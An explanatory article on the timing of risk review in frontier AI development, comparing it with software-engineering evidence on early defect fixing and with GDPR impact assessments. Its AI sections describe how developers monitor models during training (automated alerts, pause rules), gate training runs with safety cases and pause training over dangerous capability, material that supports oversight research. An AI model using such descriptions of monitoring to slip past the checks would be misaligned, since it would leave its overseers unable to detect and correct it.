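# At Which Stage of AI Model Development Should Risk Review Be Involved?

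## What is risk review, and at which stages can it happen?

Risk review is an examination of possible harms by people with the authority to change, delay or stop the work. In AI, that work is usually developing a frontier model, a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its day, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A company can spend many months on one. Reviewers can get involved at almost any stage, from the meeting where managers first plan the model to after customers have started using it. The timing heavily affects what reviewers can find out and what they can still change.

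Risk reviews mix two kinds of question. Safety review deals with what the model can do and tends to do, while policy review deals with which uses, data and releases are acceptable. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a UK government catalogue of practices, lists decisions that warrant care, and many of them are at least partly policy questions: which models to develop, which datasets to train on, and whether to offer a model as a hosted service or let anyone download it. The distinction affects timing because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, but people can debate whether to train on medical records before training begins.

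Suppose a company is about to unintentionally build a model that gives dangerous biological help. Many developers' policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes one of OpenAI's thresholds, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A safety reviewer would ask whether the new model crosses that threshold. A policy reviewer would ask who should still get such help, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker may type nearly the same question.

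### From a plan to a product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the science, divides development into stages that run from data collection to monitoring after release. These stages often overlap and loop back, and different companies sometimes carry out different ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, uses only three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The boundaries between stages are therefore partly a matter of convention, though the stages do roughly follow an order.

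At the planning stage, reviewers have only a proposal (how large a model, on what data, for what purpose) and whatever the company learned from its previous models. The UK government suggested using that evidence, along with expert forecasts, to assess risk before development, because a dangerous model can do harm even if the company never releases it, since someone may steal or leak it. In the biological case, reviewers might see that the last model came close to the threshold and expect a bigger one to cross it. They could ask for tighter security around the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), a smaller model, or no model at all. Changing the plan at this stage takes only argument and some delay, but the reviewers are guessing about what the model will be able to do.

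Next the developers collect and clean the training data. At this stage reviewers can look at sources, samples and the rules for data filtering, which removes chosen material before the model is trained on it. They could ask the team to take out papers on making pathogens more dangerous, for example. A new filter takes engineering time, removes some useful knowledge, and will make mistakes. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe filtering as deceptively difficult, partly because internet text comes in so many languages and whether a passage is harmful depends on context. They also point to early evidence that filtering may robustly prevent a model from learning complex subjects such as science, but not from picking up simpler tendencies such as toxicity. If that holds up, review at this stage will help more with dangerous biology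 than with most other risks.

Next comes pre-training, the first and usually largest training phase, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Reviewers can test checkpoints, the copies of the model that engineers save along the way, but changing course is now much harder than it was before training began. If a test shows that the model knows a great deal about pathogens, deleting the papers it learned from won't remove that knowledge. The team can go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue on different data, start again, or leave the knowledge in and try to suppress it later. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure includes staff and data as well as computing, so repeating the training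 run would cost less, but still a lot.

A test of the half-finished model may also reveal less about the finished one than it would have a few years ago, because recent gains in ability have come increasingly from later training and from letting models compute for longer when people use them.

In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour and skills, much of it through reinforcement learning (RL), where the model tries tasks and earns rewards for results that score well. Reviewers can now see for the first time how something close to the final product answers questions, when it refuses, and what it does with tools. They could have biology experts question the model, then ask developers to change the reward so that it learns to refuse dangerous requests. This is far cheaper than repeating pre-training, and developers already alternate between training and testing at this stage.

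Pausing training can still be expensive. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) reports that OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, after a security incident and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's highest threshold for cyber ability. OpenAI also kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and tests. It reports "great cost and delays" to its research but doesn't give a figure.

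Next, the company may start using the model in its own research and operations, which is called internal deployment. Reviewers then have records of real work instead of test results, and they can still restrict who has access and which tools the model can use. The drawback is mostly that the model becomes less useful to the company's own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on what it had seen. Review at this stage might well miss the biological danger, since software engineers seldom ask about pathogens. Outsiders know much less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on release, as Ziosi and colleagues note, although the most advanced systems often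 go into internal use first.

External deployment means making the model available to customers or the public. Developers combine the model with other parts, such as an interface and a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers, and reviewers can now examine the whole system. They might ask for a stricter filter on biology, access for verified scientists only, or a later release date. Each of these changes loses sales or annoys legitimate users, but none requires a new model.

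After release, reviewers can examine evidence of harm as well as ability. Many harms emerge only when other businesses build the model into their products and large numbers of people use it, and no earlier test reproduces those conditions very well. A company that hosts its model can ban accounts, adjust filters, train the model further, or withdraw it, though withdrawal disrupts customers who have come to depend on it. A company that has published the weights can do almost none of this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to settle the relevant design and training choices before release because they cannot revise them afterward, and adds that copies are hard to trace once they spread.

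So changing a model gets much harder at two points, once it has learned from its data and, for open models, again once the weights are public. Safety engineers have a separate reason for preferring early measures, which Ziosi and colleagues take from the standards for hazardous industries. Engineers try first to make a system inherently safe, then add guards where that fails, and rely on instructions last, because guards break and people ignore instructions. In AI, filtering the training data is the closest equivalent to inherently safe design, a filter on answers is a guard, and a list of forbidden uses is an instruction. This is a decent argument for reviewing early if the early measure works, but Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether data filtering does.

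### Advice, gates and continuous oversight

Reviewers can be present at a stage without having much say in it, and in the weakest form of involvement they only give advice. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises the leadership, which then decides whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Advice doesn't hold up development, so it can start very early, but a company in a hurry can also proceed against it.

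A gate is a point in development that work may not pass until a review has approved it. The most familiar gate comes just before public release, but a company can put gates anywhere. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for a gate during training, which would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. Unlike advice, a gate can stop work, but its review covers only the model as it is that day. If the biological ability appears a week later, the reviewers will not learn of it until the next gate.

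Continuous oversight covers the periods between gates, and some of it is automatic. In the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026, software inspects the model's activity during training and testing that involve tool use, and sends its most serious alerts to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring continually uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

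Some continuous oversight comes from outside the company. In an embedded assessment, outsiders review a developer's work with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as having begun such work there. This access lets reviewers see the developer's work but doesn't by itself give them the authority to stop any of it.

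### The Collingridge dilemma

The underlying difficulty is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can control it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Later they do know enough, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as a tension between knowledge and control, and explains more specifically why control becomes difficult. By the time the harms are clear, there are people and businesses with an interest in keeping the technology going.

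The same pattern holds within the development of a single model. At the planning stage, reviewers could change any part of the plan, but they have nothing to test yet. By the time they can study millions of real conversations, the model has been released and the easy changes are no longer possible.

People have managed the risks of some technologies well, though the dilemma, taken literally, would make effective review impossible at any stage. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites civil aviation and decades of pollution control as successes. It argues that people did best where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, or where they could build many layers of precaution into the system. They did worse with new mechanisms of harm, and with technologies whose capabilities are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined", which fairly describes a general-purpose model.

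The dilemma is therefore more severe for some AI risks than for others. Biologists knew about dangerous pathogens long before language models existed, so a reviewer can say at the planning stage what to filter and what to test for. The failures that OpenAI found in its long-running model were of a new kind, and only actual use revealed them. A planning-stage review that works for a model's help with dangerous pathogens may do little to catch misbehavior nobody has yet thought of.

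Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, much of which is about keeping options open and making decisions that can be corrected later. For an AI developer, that would mean saving checkpoints, releasing a model to a few users before many, and hosting it before publishing its weights (if the developer publishes them at all). A company can also apply what it learned too late about one model early in the development of the next.

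Deciding when to involve risk review thus means deciding both when reviewers first join the work and when they may stop it. Companies already treat these decisions separately. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and during development for one that reaches "Critical", whether or not the company plans to release it. Reviewers who follow a model from the start would therefore have grounds to halt it at different stages, depending on what they find.

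The dilemma applies mostly to reviewers' power to stop development. Involving reviewers early takes some staff time and gives them a chance to ask for the right tests. Letting them stop a training run early, based on a forecast, could end work on a harmless and useful model, but if they have to wait for proof, the model may already be finished and nobody may want to discard it. The usual argument for accepting mistaken early stops is that fixing problems late costs much more, a claim best known from software engineering.

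## Does fixing security flaws early really cost less?

Software developers call moving testing and review earlier in a project "shifting left", because timelines usually run from left to right. The main argument for it is that a flaw costs far more to fix the longer it stays in a system, a claim known as the delayed issue effect. In the most popular version of the claim, a flaw that costs $1 to fix during design costs $100 once customers are using the product. Most of the data on this covers software defects in general, not just security flaws.

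It makes sense that fixing a flaw early would cost less. McConnell (2001) points out in *An Ounce of Prevention* that changing one sentence in the requirements (the description of what the software must do) can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the user manual. A mistake in that sentence is cheap to correct on the day someone writes it. The dispute is over how fast the cost rises after that, and whether it rises for every kind of flaw.

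### Where the hundredfold figure came from

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, first described how fixes cost more the later they are made in 1976, and drew the best-known curve of this effect in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. The data came from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. On large projects, the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold before the code reached customers. Boehm also drew a much flatter line for small projects, which people quote less often. Nobody can recheck the curve now because, according to Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, the underlying data points are unpublished, and for two of the four companies it isn't clear whether "cost" meant hours of work or money.

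Boehm later softened the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that a fix after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than one during requirements and design, and explained that they had added the word "often". For small, noncritical systems, they put the ratio at about 5 to 1. Even for large critical systems, they thought good architecture could lower it a lot by confining most fixes to one self-contained module. Their example was a million-line military system. Menzies and colleagues report that design changes on that system took only about twice the effort of code changes.

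Many articles credit the figure to a different source, the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". The numbers appear in a widely used textbook by Roger Pressman: an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing, and 60 to 100 after release. Pressman cited IBM course notes from 1981. The programmer Laurent Bossavit looked for the underlying research. Bossavit's *Rubric* recounts that the institute turned out to be an internal training programme and that no project data ever surfaced. Any data that did exist would date from 1981 at the latest, and possibly from the 1960s. Hillel Wayne reviewed the research in 2021 for the newsletter Computer Things and concluded that the IBM study "doesn't exist".

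Weak numbers like these survived partly because writers copied them from one another. Menzies and colleagues examined a 2004 table that listed nine sources for the effect. Only one, Boehm's book, used data from real projects, and four were made-up examples. *Diseased disciplines* traces another chart whose meaning changed as writers copied it. The original showed that early mistakes cost more the later they are found, but the chart ended up showing that flaws found in the field cost more the earlier they were made. Wilson (2021), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, admits to teaching Boehm's curve for over twenty years, and found it in all four undergraduate textbooks still on the shelf.

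The hundredfold figure has some support beyond Boehm. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a research workshop that fixes after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones on large projects, though they gave no raw data. NASA's Johnson Space Center, however, found almost no increase for certain noncritical defects, which took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. A ratio of 100 may well have been accurate for some big projects of the 1970s, when programmers still worked with punch cards. Off the Wall Security's *Why I don't Myth the Old Days* (2023) defends the figure in roughly this way, arguing that critics forget how different software development was when the number first circulated.

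### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues tested the effect on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, in what they believed was the largest study of it. The projects included banking systems, consumer applications, engineering tools and medical devices, mostly in the United States and Mexico. They were fairly small, with a median team of six people and a median length of two months. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, where two of the researchers worked. Developers who follow it log their working time to the minute and record each defect not caught in the step where it arose, along with the step where they removed it.

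The researchers measured delay as the gap between those two steps. They measured effort by dividing the total time a team spent working on a review or test, excluding interruptions, by the number of defects fixed. If three people spent half an hour on a review and fixed nine defects, each defect counted as ten minutes. This includes the time spent finding the defect, repairing it and checking the repair. The method probably overstates the effort required for late fixes, since a long test may turn up only a few defects, so it should have made a delayed issue effect easier to see.

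The median times for mistakes in the requirements and in the code, in minutes per defect, were as follows. A dash means the combination is impossible or had fewer than 30 cases.

| Step at which the team fixed the defect | Requirements mistakes | Coding mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | – |
| Design review | 10 | – |
| Code inspection | 13 | 10 |
| Unit test (one piece at a time) | 10 | 12 |
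| Integration test (pieces combined) | 33 | 14 |
| System test | 24 | 13 |
| Acceptance test (with users) | – | 16 |

A typical coding mistake took 10 minutes to fix at the first check and 16 at the last check before delivery. Fix times for requirements mistakes rose more, but only to about two and a half times the starting figure. Nearly all of these differences were too small or too erratic to pass the researchers' statistical tests. The one exception was mistakes made in project planning, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing. The pattern was similar for slow fixes, with the 90th percentile for requirements mistakes rising from 42 minutes to 126. The researchers concluded that late fixes were not consistently or substantially harder.

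This doesn't prove that fixing flaws later takes no longer. Fix times varied so much that, for most combinations, the range covered by the middle half of cases was larger than the median. A study with data this noisy could easily miss a doubling in fix time, but it would be very unlikely to miss a hundredfold increase, and there was no sign of one.

A bigger problem is that the data stops at delivery, while the popular claim is about flaws in products that people already use. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep increases well before delivery, so some sign of an increase should have appeared in this data. That's a fair point against Boehm's curve, but it doesn't address costs that begin only at release, such as getting a patch to every customer or cleaning up after an attack.

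The study also did not account for how serious each defect was, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to comments and other documentation. Serious defects may follow a different pattern. Boehm and Basili mention nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime, and the median fix time is a poor guide to defects that rare.

The effect may have been missing because these teams were unusually careful. The Team Software Process has developers review their own work and then each other's at every step. The researchers don't claim that their result holds for teams that work in other ways, and they allow that the effect may persist in high-assurance software, complex architectures and badly run projects.

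Derek Jones, who collects data on software engineering, did find an increase. His 2021 Shape of Code post, *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, plots the time taken to fix 7,000 defects in one safety-critical project against the number of phases between making each mistake and finding it. Fix time grew roughly with the square root of that distance. By that rule, a mistake found four phases later takes twice as long to fix as one found a single phase later, and one found nine phases later takes three times as long. Jones treats all phases as equally far apart, and expects a better model might change the shape of the curve but not its upward direction. This is only one project, though a modest rise also fits the medians from the 171 projects fairly well.

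Jones's *Another question* gives a mostly practical explanation for high costs. Code that is cheap to run is generally cheap to fix. Fixes get expensive when engineers need costly hardware to test them, or when many devices are already in the field. A company that runs its software on its own servers can replace a faulty version itself. If the software sits in a device with no internet connection, someone may have to visit the customer, or the customer may have to ship the device back.

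### Coding mistakes and design choices

The timing of review matters more for some defects than for others, which an average over all defects doesn't show. If a programmer forgets to check the length of a password, someone can usually add the check later in a few lines. A design choice is harder to reverse because other people build on it. Wayne cites an analysis by the software researcher Dewayne Perry, in which the bugs that took six days or more to fix included features that interfered with one another and poor performance across the whole system. These problems are easier to catch in the requirements or in a model of the design than in finished code. Wayne tentatively concludes from this and a few other papers that the most expensive bugs tend to be design problems, though without having checked the papers closely.

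The choice of programming language is one such decision, and Google's Android operating system shows how much it can affect security. In C and C++, programmers manage the computer's memory themselves, and a mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't access. Attackers can use these memory-safety flaws to take control of a device. Languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of these flaws automatically. Around 2019, the Android team began writing new code mainly in these safer languages and left most of the old code unchanged.

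Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 (Google, 2024), and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the share below 20% for 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, so the smaller share is not just the result of other kinds of flaws becoming more common. ThreatDown gives Google's count as 223 in 2019 and 85 in 2022, and Google projected 36 for all of 2024.

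The flaws became rarer quickly even though most of the code was still in the old languages. Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. In Google's simulation of this, a flaw survives for 2.5 years on average. If the chance of finding it stays constant, the share of flaws left after *t* years is e^(−*t*/2.5), so five-year-old code would have about 14% as many flaws per line as new code. Once the team mostly stopped adding new memory-safety flaws, the old ones dwindled without a rewrite. Google also worked on making the old code safer over the same period, so the change of language may not explain the whole decline.

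Vander Stoep reports that engineers had found one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with a historical figure of around 1,000 for C and C++. An estimate based on one flaw is shaky, and people have had much longer to find flaws in the C and C++ code, but even with 100 more flaws, the Rust code would have only about one-fiftieth as many per line.

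Rust, the safer language, didn't slow the team down either. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and engineers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google compared similarly sized changes made by overlapping groups of developers, but it didn't assign tasks to languages at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work teams chose to do in Rust.

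These figures show the benefit of a decision that prevents most flaws of one kind, not what it costs to fix a flaw early instead of late. "Early" also has a narrower meaning here than in the slogan. Android was already more than ten years old when the team changed course, so the decision came early only for code that nobody had written yet.

Even with prevention, later defences were still needed. The one flaw in the Rust code was an overflow, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory while programs run, surrounds some blocks with protected areas. These made the flaw impossible to exploit and turned silent corruption into a visible crash, which helped engineers find the problem. Plenty of other flaws remain. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports over 200 fixes in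 a single month.

### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

Changing languages deals with one class of flaw. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) is a much broader attempt to address security earlier, with security work at every step of development. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) presents the SDL as a process for developing software that has to withstand malicious attack. Microsoft requires its development teams to follow it.

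As Microsoft describes it, the current version begins before a project starts, with security training for all staff and extra training for developers. Each team then writes down security and privacy requirements based on the data the product will handle, known threats and past incidents. During design, the team makes a threat model by drawing how data moves between parts of the system, looking for places where an attacker could interfere, and deciding what to do about each. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends setting aside at least two hours for the meeting. The first hour is usually spent agreeing on how the system works, and the second on finding threats.

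Developers then write the code with approved tools that have security checks built in. Someone other than the author must review each change, and Microsoft lets that reviewer block it. Automated tools scan the code for common flaws and passwords left in it, and test how the program handles malformed input (fuzzing). The team must fix what the tools find before it can get approval to release. New features and major changes also go through a final security and privacy review.

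Even then, Microsoft releases the software gradually, first to the team that made it, then to all Microsoft employees, then to outside users who have opted in, and finally to the rest of the world in stages. After that, Microsoft monitors its services for attacks, and both its own staff and outside testers regularly try to break into them. A good part of the SDL therefore happens late, though people often cite it as a model of early review.

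The best evidence that the SDL worked comes from Windows Server 2003, the first Microsoft operating system developed using large parts of the process. Michael Howard, one of the SDL's designers, said in an interview Microsoft published that Server 2003 had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000. In another Microsoft comparison, the number of serious security bulletins, which announce fixes, in the first 320 days after each product's release fell from 40 to 9. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives totals of 62 and 24 bulletins, and notes that Howard avoided conclusive claims.

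That caution was reasonable. The counts all show a large drop, but they compare one product with its predecessor and come from the company that made both. A single bulletin can also cover several flaws. Windows Server 2003 differed from Windows 2000 in other ways too, and nobody made a second version without the SDL for comparison. Even if the SDL caused the whole drop, the numbers can't show whether the threat models, the code reviews or the final checks contributed most. Microsoft also says the process reduces development costs, but gives no figures for that.

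Microsoft keeps revising the process. In 2023 it added six requirements, dropped six and made major changes to 19 others, according to Microsoft (2024). It is now extending the SDL to AI, but Microsoft (2026) warns that model updates, new tools and changes in the behaviour of AI agents come faster than traditional reviews can handle, which leaves less time to test them or observe their long-term effects. It also advises against treating security policy as a checklist, partly because AI systems can respond differently to the same input.

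### What earlier checks cost

All of this takes people's time, much of it developers' time. They attend the threat-modelling meetings, review their colleagues' code and deal with whatever the scanners report. Some of those reports are false alarms, but a developer still has to read the code to find that out. Google found that teams typically need constant pressure to run bug-hunting tools, sort through the results and make the fixes. The tools therefore cover only a small part of the code. Even heavily fuzzed software has turned out to contain flaws.

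AI may worsen this problem before easing it, because it lets people find possible flaws much faster. Microsoft's *From capability to responsibility* (2026) argues that faster discovery improves security only if teams can confirm, rank and repair the flaws at the same pace. Otherwise, looking for flaws earlier in development mostly adds to the backlog of unrepaired flaws.

Careful development also costs more at the outset. Boehm and Basili estimated, from data on 161 projects, that highly dependable software costs about 50% more per line to develop than software with low dependability. But it is cheaper to maintain, and the two cost about the same over a typical life, in which maintenance makes up 70% of the cost. That comparison leaves out the harm that failures do to the business. For an ordinary billing system, they estimated that this harm would make the less dependable software about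 three times as expensive to own. The extra care probably isn't worth it for a small tool that someone will use for only a month.

Some flaws aren't visible early. Boehm and Basili found that code reviews by colleagues catch a median of 60% of defects, with a range of 31% to 93% across studies. Reviewers are worse at catching problems that appear only when the program runs, such as two processes interfering with each other. Jones notes that some mistakes show up only when engineers put the parts together. People who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try the software, and users often can't say what they need until they have tried a prototype. Boehm and Basili therefore count some late changes, which a stricter early review could not have prevented, as a normal part of learning what to build.

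The hundredfold figure is a poor basis for deciding when to review. For ordinary coding mistakes, the better data suggests that a fix late in development takes perhaps one and a half to three times as long as an early one. That saving can easily disappear if the early check is slow or often wrong. The case for early review is much stronger for decisions that a lot of later work will depend on, and for products that are hard to update after release. It is also much stronger when a safer option already exists. Android's engineers knew what memory-safety flaws looked like and had languages that prevented them, so they didn't have to guess which harms to plan for.

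AI developers face both kinds of problem. A badly worded refusal is closer to a coding mistake, while the choice of pre-training data is more like the choice of a programming language. Unlike the Android team, AI developers can't leave the old part alone and wait for its flaws to dwindle, because dangerous knowledge in a model doesn't fade with age.

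## What does privacy law show about review before a system is built?

European privacy law requires early review, which most software companies otherwise do by choice. Since 2018, organisations that handle personal data in the EU have had to build in protection from the start and, for risky projects, assess the possible harm before they begin. Personal data, like dangerous knowledge, is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

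### From Cavoukian's principles to the GDPR

Privacy by design means building privacy protection into a system from the start instead of adding it later. Fordham University's *Privacy by Design* traces the term to a mid-1990s framework by Ann Cavoukian, then privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada. Under Cavoukian's seven principles, designers should prevent harm to privacy rather than repair it, make the private setting the default, and embed protection in the design without sacrificing the system's function. They should also keep data secure until they destroy it, let outsiders check how the system works, and put users' interests first. In *Privacy by Design*, Cavoukian wants protection in place "prior to the first element of information being collected". The principles are aims more than instructions, so an engineer can't tell from them, for example, how long a photo app may keep facial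 data.

Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to take suitable measures, such as replacing names with codes, both when it decides how to process data and while it does so. By default, the organisation may use only the data it needs for each purpose. The duty takes account of cost and available technology, which leaves plenty of room to argue about how much protection is enough. Article 25 applies to whoever decides how to use the data, which may not be the company that wrote the software.

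Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts a project that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. If the risk would remain high despite the planned safeguards, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the regulator before starting, and the regulator can forbid the project.

### One impact assessment, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to train a model on ten years of patient notes to predict who will need to return within a month. Staff first check whether they need an assessment, and they do, because Article 35 lists large-scale use of health data as a case that always requires one.

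They then describe which notes the model will learn from, who will see them, how long the hospital will keep the training set, and what doctors will do with the predictions. To write this down, they may have to make decisions that nobody has made yet, such as whether an outside developer can keep a copy of the data.

Next, they ask whether the project needs all this data. Five years of notes might be enough, or the model might do nearly as well with only diagnoses and dates. Dropping the doctors' written comments is easy at this point, but after training it would mean retraining the model.

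The staff then list the risks to patients, rather than to the hospital, and judge how likely and serious each one is. The model might repeat a passage from a patient's notes. It might underestimate the danger for people who rarely see a doctor, so that the hospital sends them home without follow-up. For each risk the staff choose safeguards, such as removing names, limiting access, and testing whether notes can be extracted from the finished model before anyone uses it. They must ask the hospital's data protection officer for advice and, where appropriate, patients for their views, but management makes the decision.

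If the remaining risk is high, the hospital sends the assessment to the regulator, which has eight weeks to reply. The regulator can take six more weeks for a complex project, and can pause the deadline while it waits for information. If the remaining risk isn't high, work can start without any outsider having read the assessment. The hospital decides for itself whether the risk is high enough to require this review, and it has an obvious reason to decide that it isn't. The maximum fine for skipping these steps is also lower, at €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €20 million or 4% for breaking the GDPR's basic principles on data use.

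Some of the answers can only be guesses, because nobody knows before training how much of the notes the model will memorise. The GDPR partly allows for this by requiring organisations to review an assessment when the risk changes. A careful hospital would reopen its assessment once it had a model to test.

EU reform has not yet changed these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. It would replace national lists of projects that do or don't need an impact assessment with EU-wide lists, and introduce a common template for the assessments. National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and the final negotiations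 cannot start until it does.

The campaign group EDRi (2026) warns that longer lists of exempt projects could weaken prevention and reduce consultation with regulators. It sees the whole reform as a move toward self-assessment and managing risks after the fact. Common lists would still help small companies find out whether they need an assessment, but they can cover only the kinds of project that somebody has already thought about.

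### What late involvement has cost

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies destroy models built on wrongly obtained data. Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever, used customers' photos to develop face recognition. The FTC alleged that Everalbum told customers it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but that for most of them it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off. In a 2021 settlement, the company agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with customers' photos.

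Everalbum could easily have prevented this by showing everyone the permission request its app already showed users in the EU and three US states, though it would then have had fewer photos to train on. The deletion probably hurt the company less than it might seem, because by then it had closed the app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said its latest model used none of those photos.

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, reached a similar settlement in 2022 over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The FTC alleged that the app had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. WW paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms made from it. Neither settlement included an estimate of what the destroyed work was worth. The same order against a frontier model could destroy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth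 of work, so a regulator might be more reluctant to issue it.

Italy's data protection authority intervened after ChatGPT was already popular. OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022, and on 20 March 2023 a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to the news site PPC Land. Ten days later the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service from the country. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had added clearer notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, none of which required a new model.

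In December 2024 the Italian privacy authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the decision against OpenAI as Europe's only final GDPR enforcement action over generative AI. PPC Land explains that the court's ruling rested almost entirely on a procedural point, whether the Italian authority had the power to judge the company. The court did not find that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully. In Italy, OpenAI lost only about a month of service, some engineering time and its legal costs, which gives other companies little reason to involve privacy reviewers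 sooner.

In June 2024, Meta was about to train AI models on public posts by adults in Europe when the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main EU regulator, asked it to wait. Meta went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier objection form, a longer notice period, and filters on both the training data and the model's answers. It didn't have to delete a model, but it waited about eleven months, far longer than ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy. The delay was partly because European regulators had not yet agreed on how the GDPR applied to AI training. Early review can therefore also be slow and expensive, especially when the reviewers are still working out the rules.

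Late changes can be costly even when no regulator requires them. WhatsApp has had end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from reading messages, since 2016, but Meta only began making it the default for personal chats on Messenger in 2023. Meta's *Privacy progress update* describes years of work and "fundamentally rebuilding many aspects" of how the app communicates. This resembles the expensive design changes in ordinary software, though Meta doesn't estimate what building Messenger that way from the start would have cost.

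These cases show that a company can lose a model, a market or a year by involving reviewers late, but they seldom show how much of that loss an earlier review would have prevented. No company ran the same project both with and without an early review. The cases are also a biased sample because they include only companies that regulators pursued. Many others have presumably skipped an assessment without consequences.

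### When a model has learned from unlawful data

While Meta waited, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, how the GDPR applies to AI models. One question was what happens to a model if its developer broke the law in training it. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) answered that regulators can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. Any such order must be proportionate, and regulators can weigh how serious the violation was, how many people's data it involved, and whether the developer could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining.

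The original breach can also make it unlawful to use the model, depending mostly on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, and the developer runs the model itself, an order to delete the data would also stop the developer from using that data later. Even without such an order, the breach can count against a developer that relies, as many do, on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that requires it to weigh its reasons for using data against the rights of the people concerned. The EDPB wants regulators to consider the unlawful training when they assess that balance.

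If a company deploys a model that another company developed, regulators should ask whether the deploying company first checked properly where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had already found a breach. A business that buys a model can therefore inherit a problem from a stage of development it took no part in.

If a developer breaches the GDPR while training a model but makes the model truly anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, and the breach should not affect its later use. Regulators can still act against the training itself, and they should not take the developer's word that the model is anonymous.

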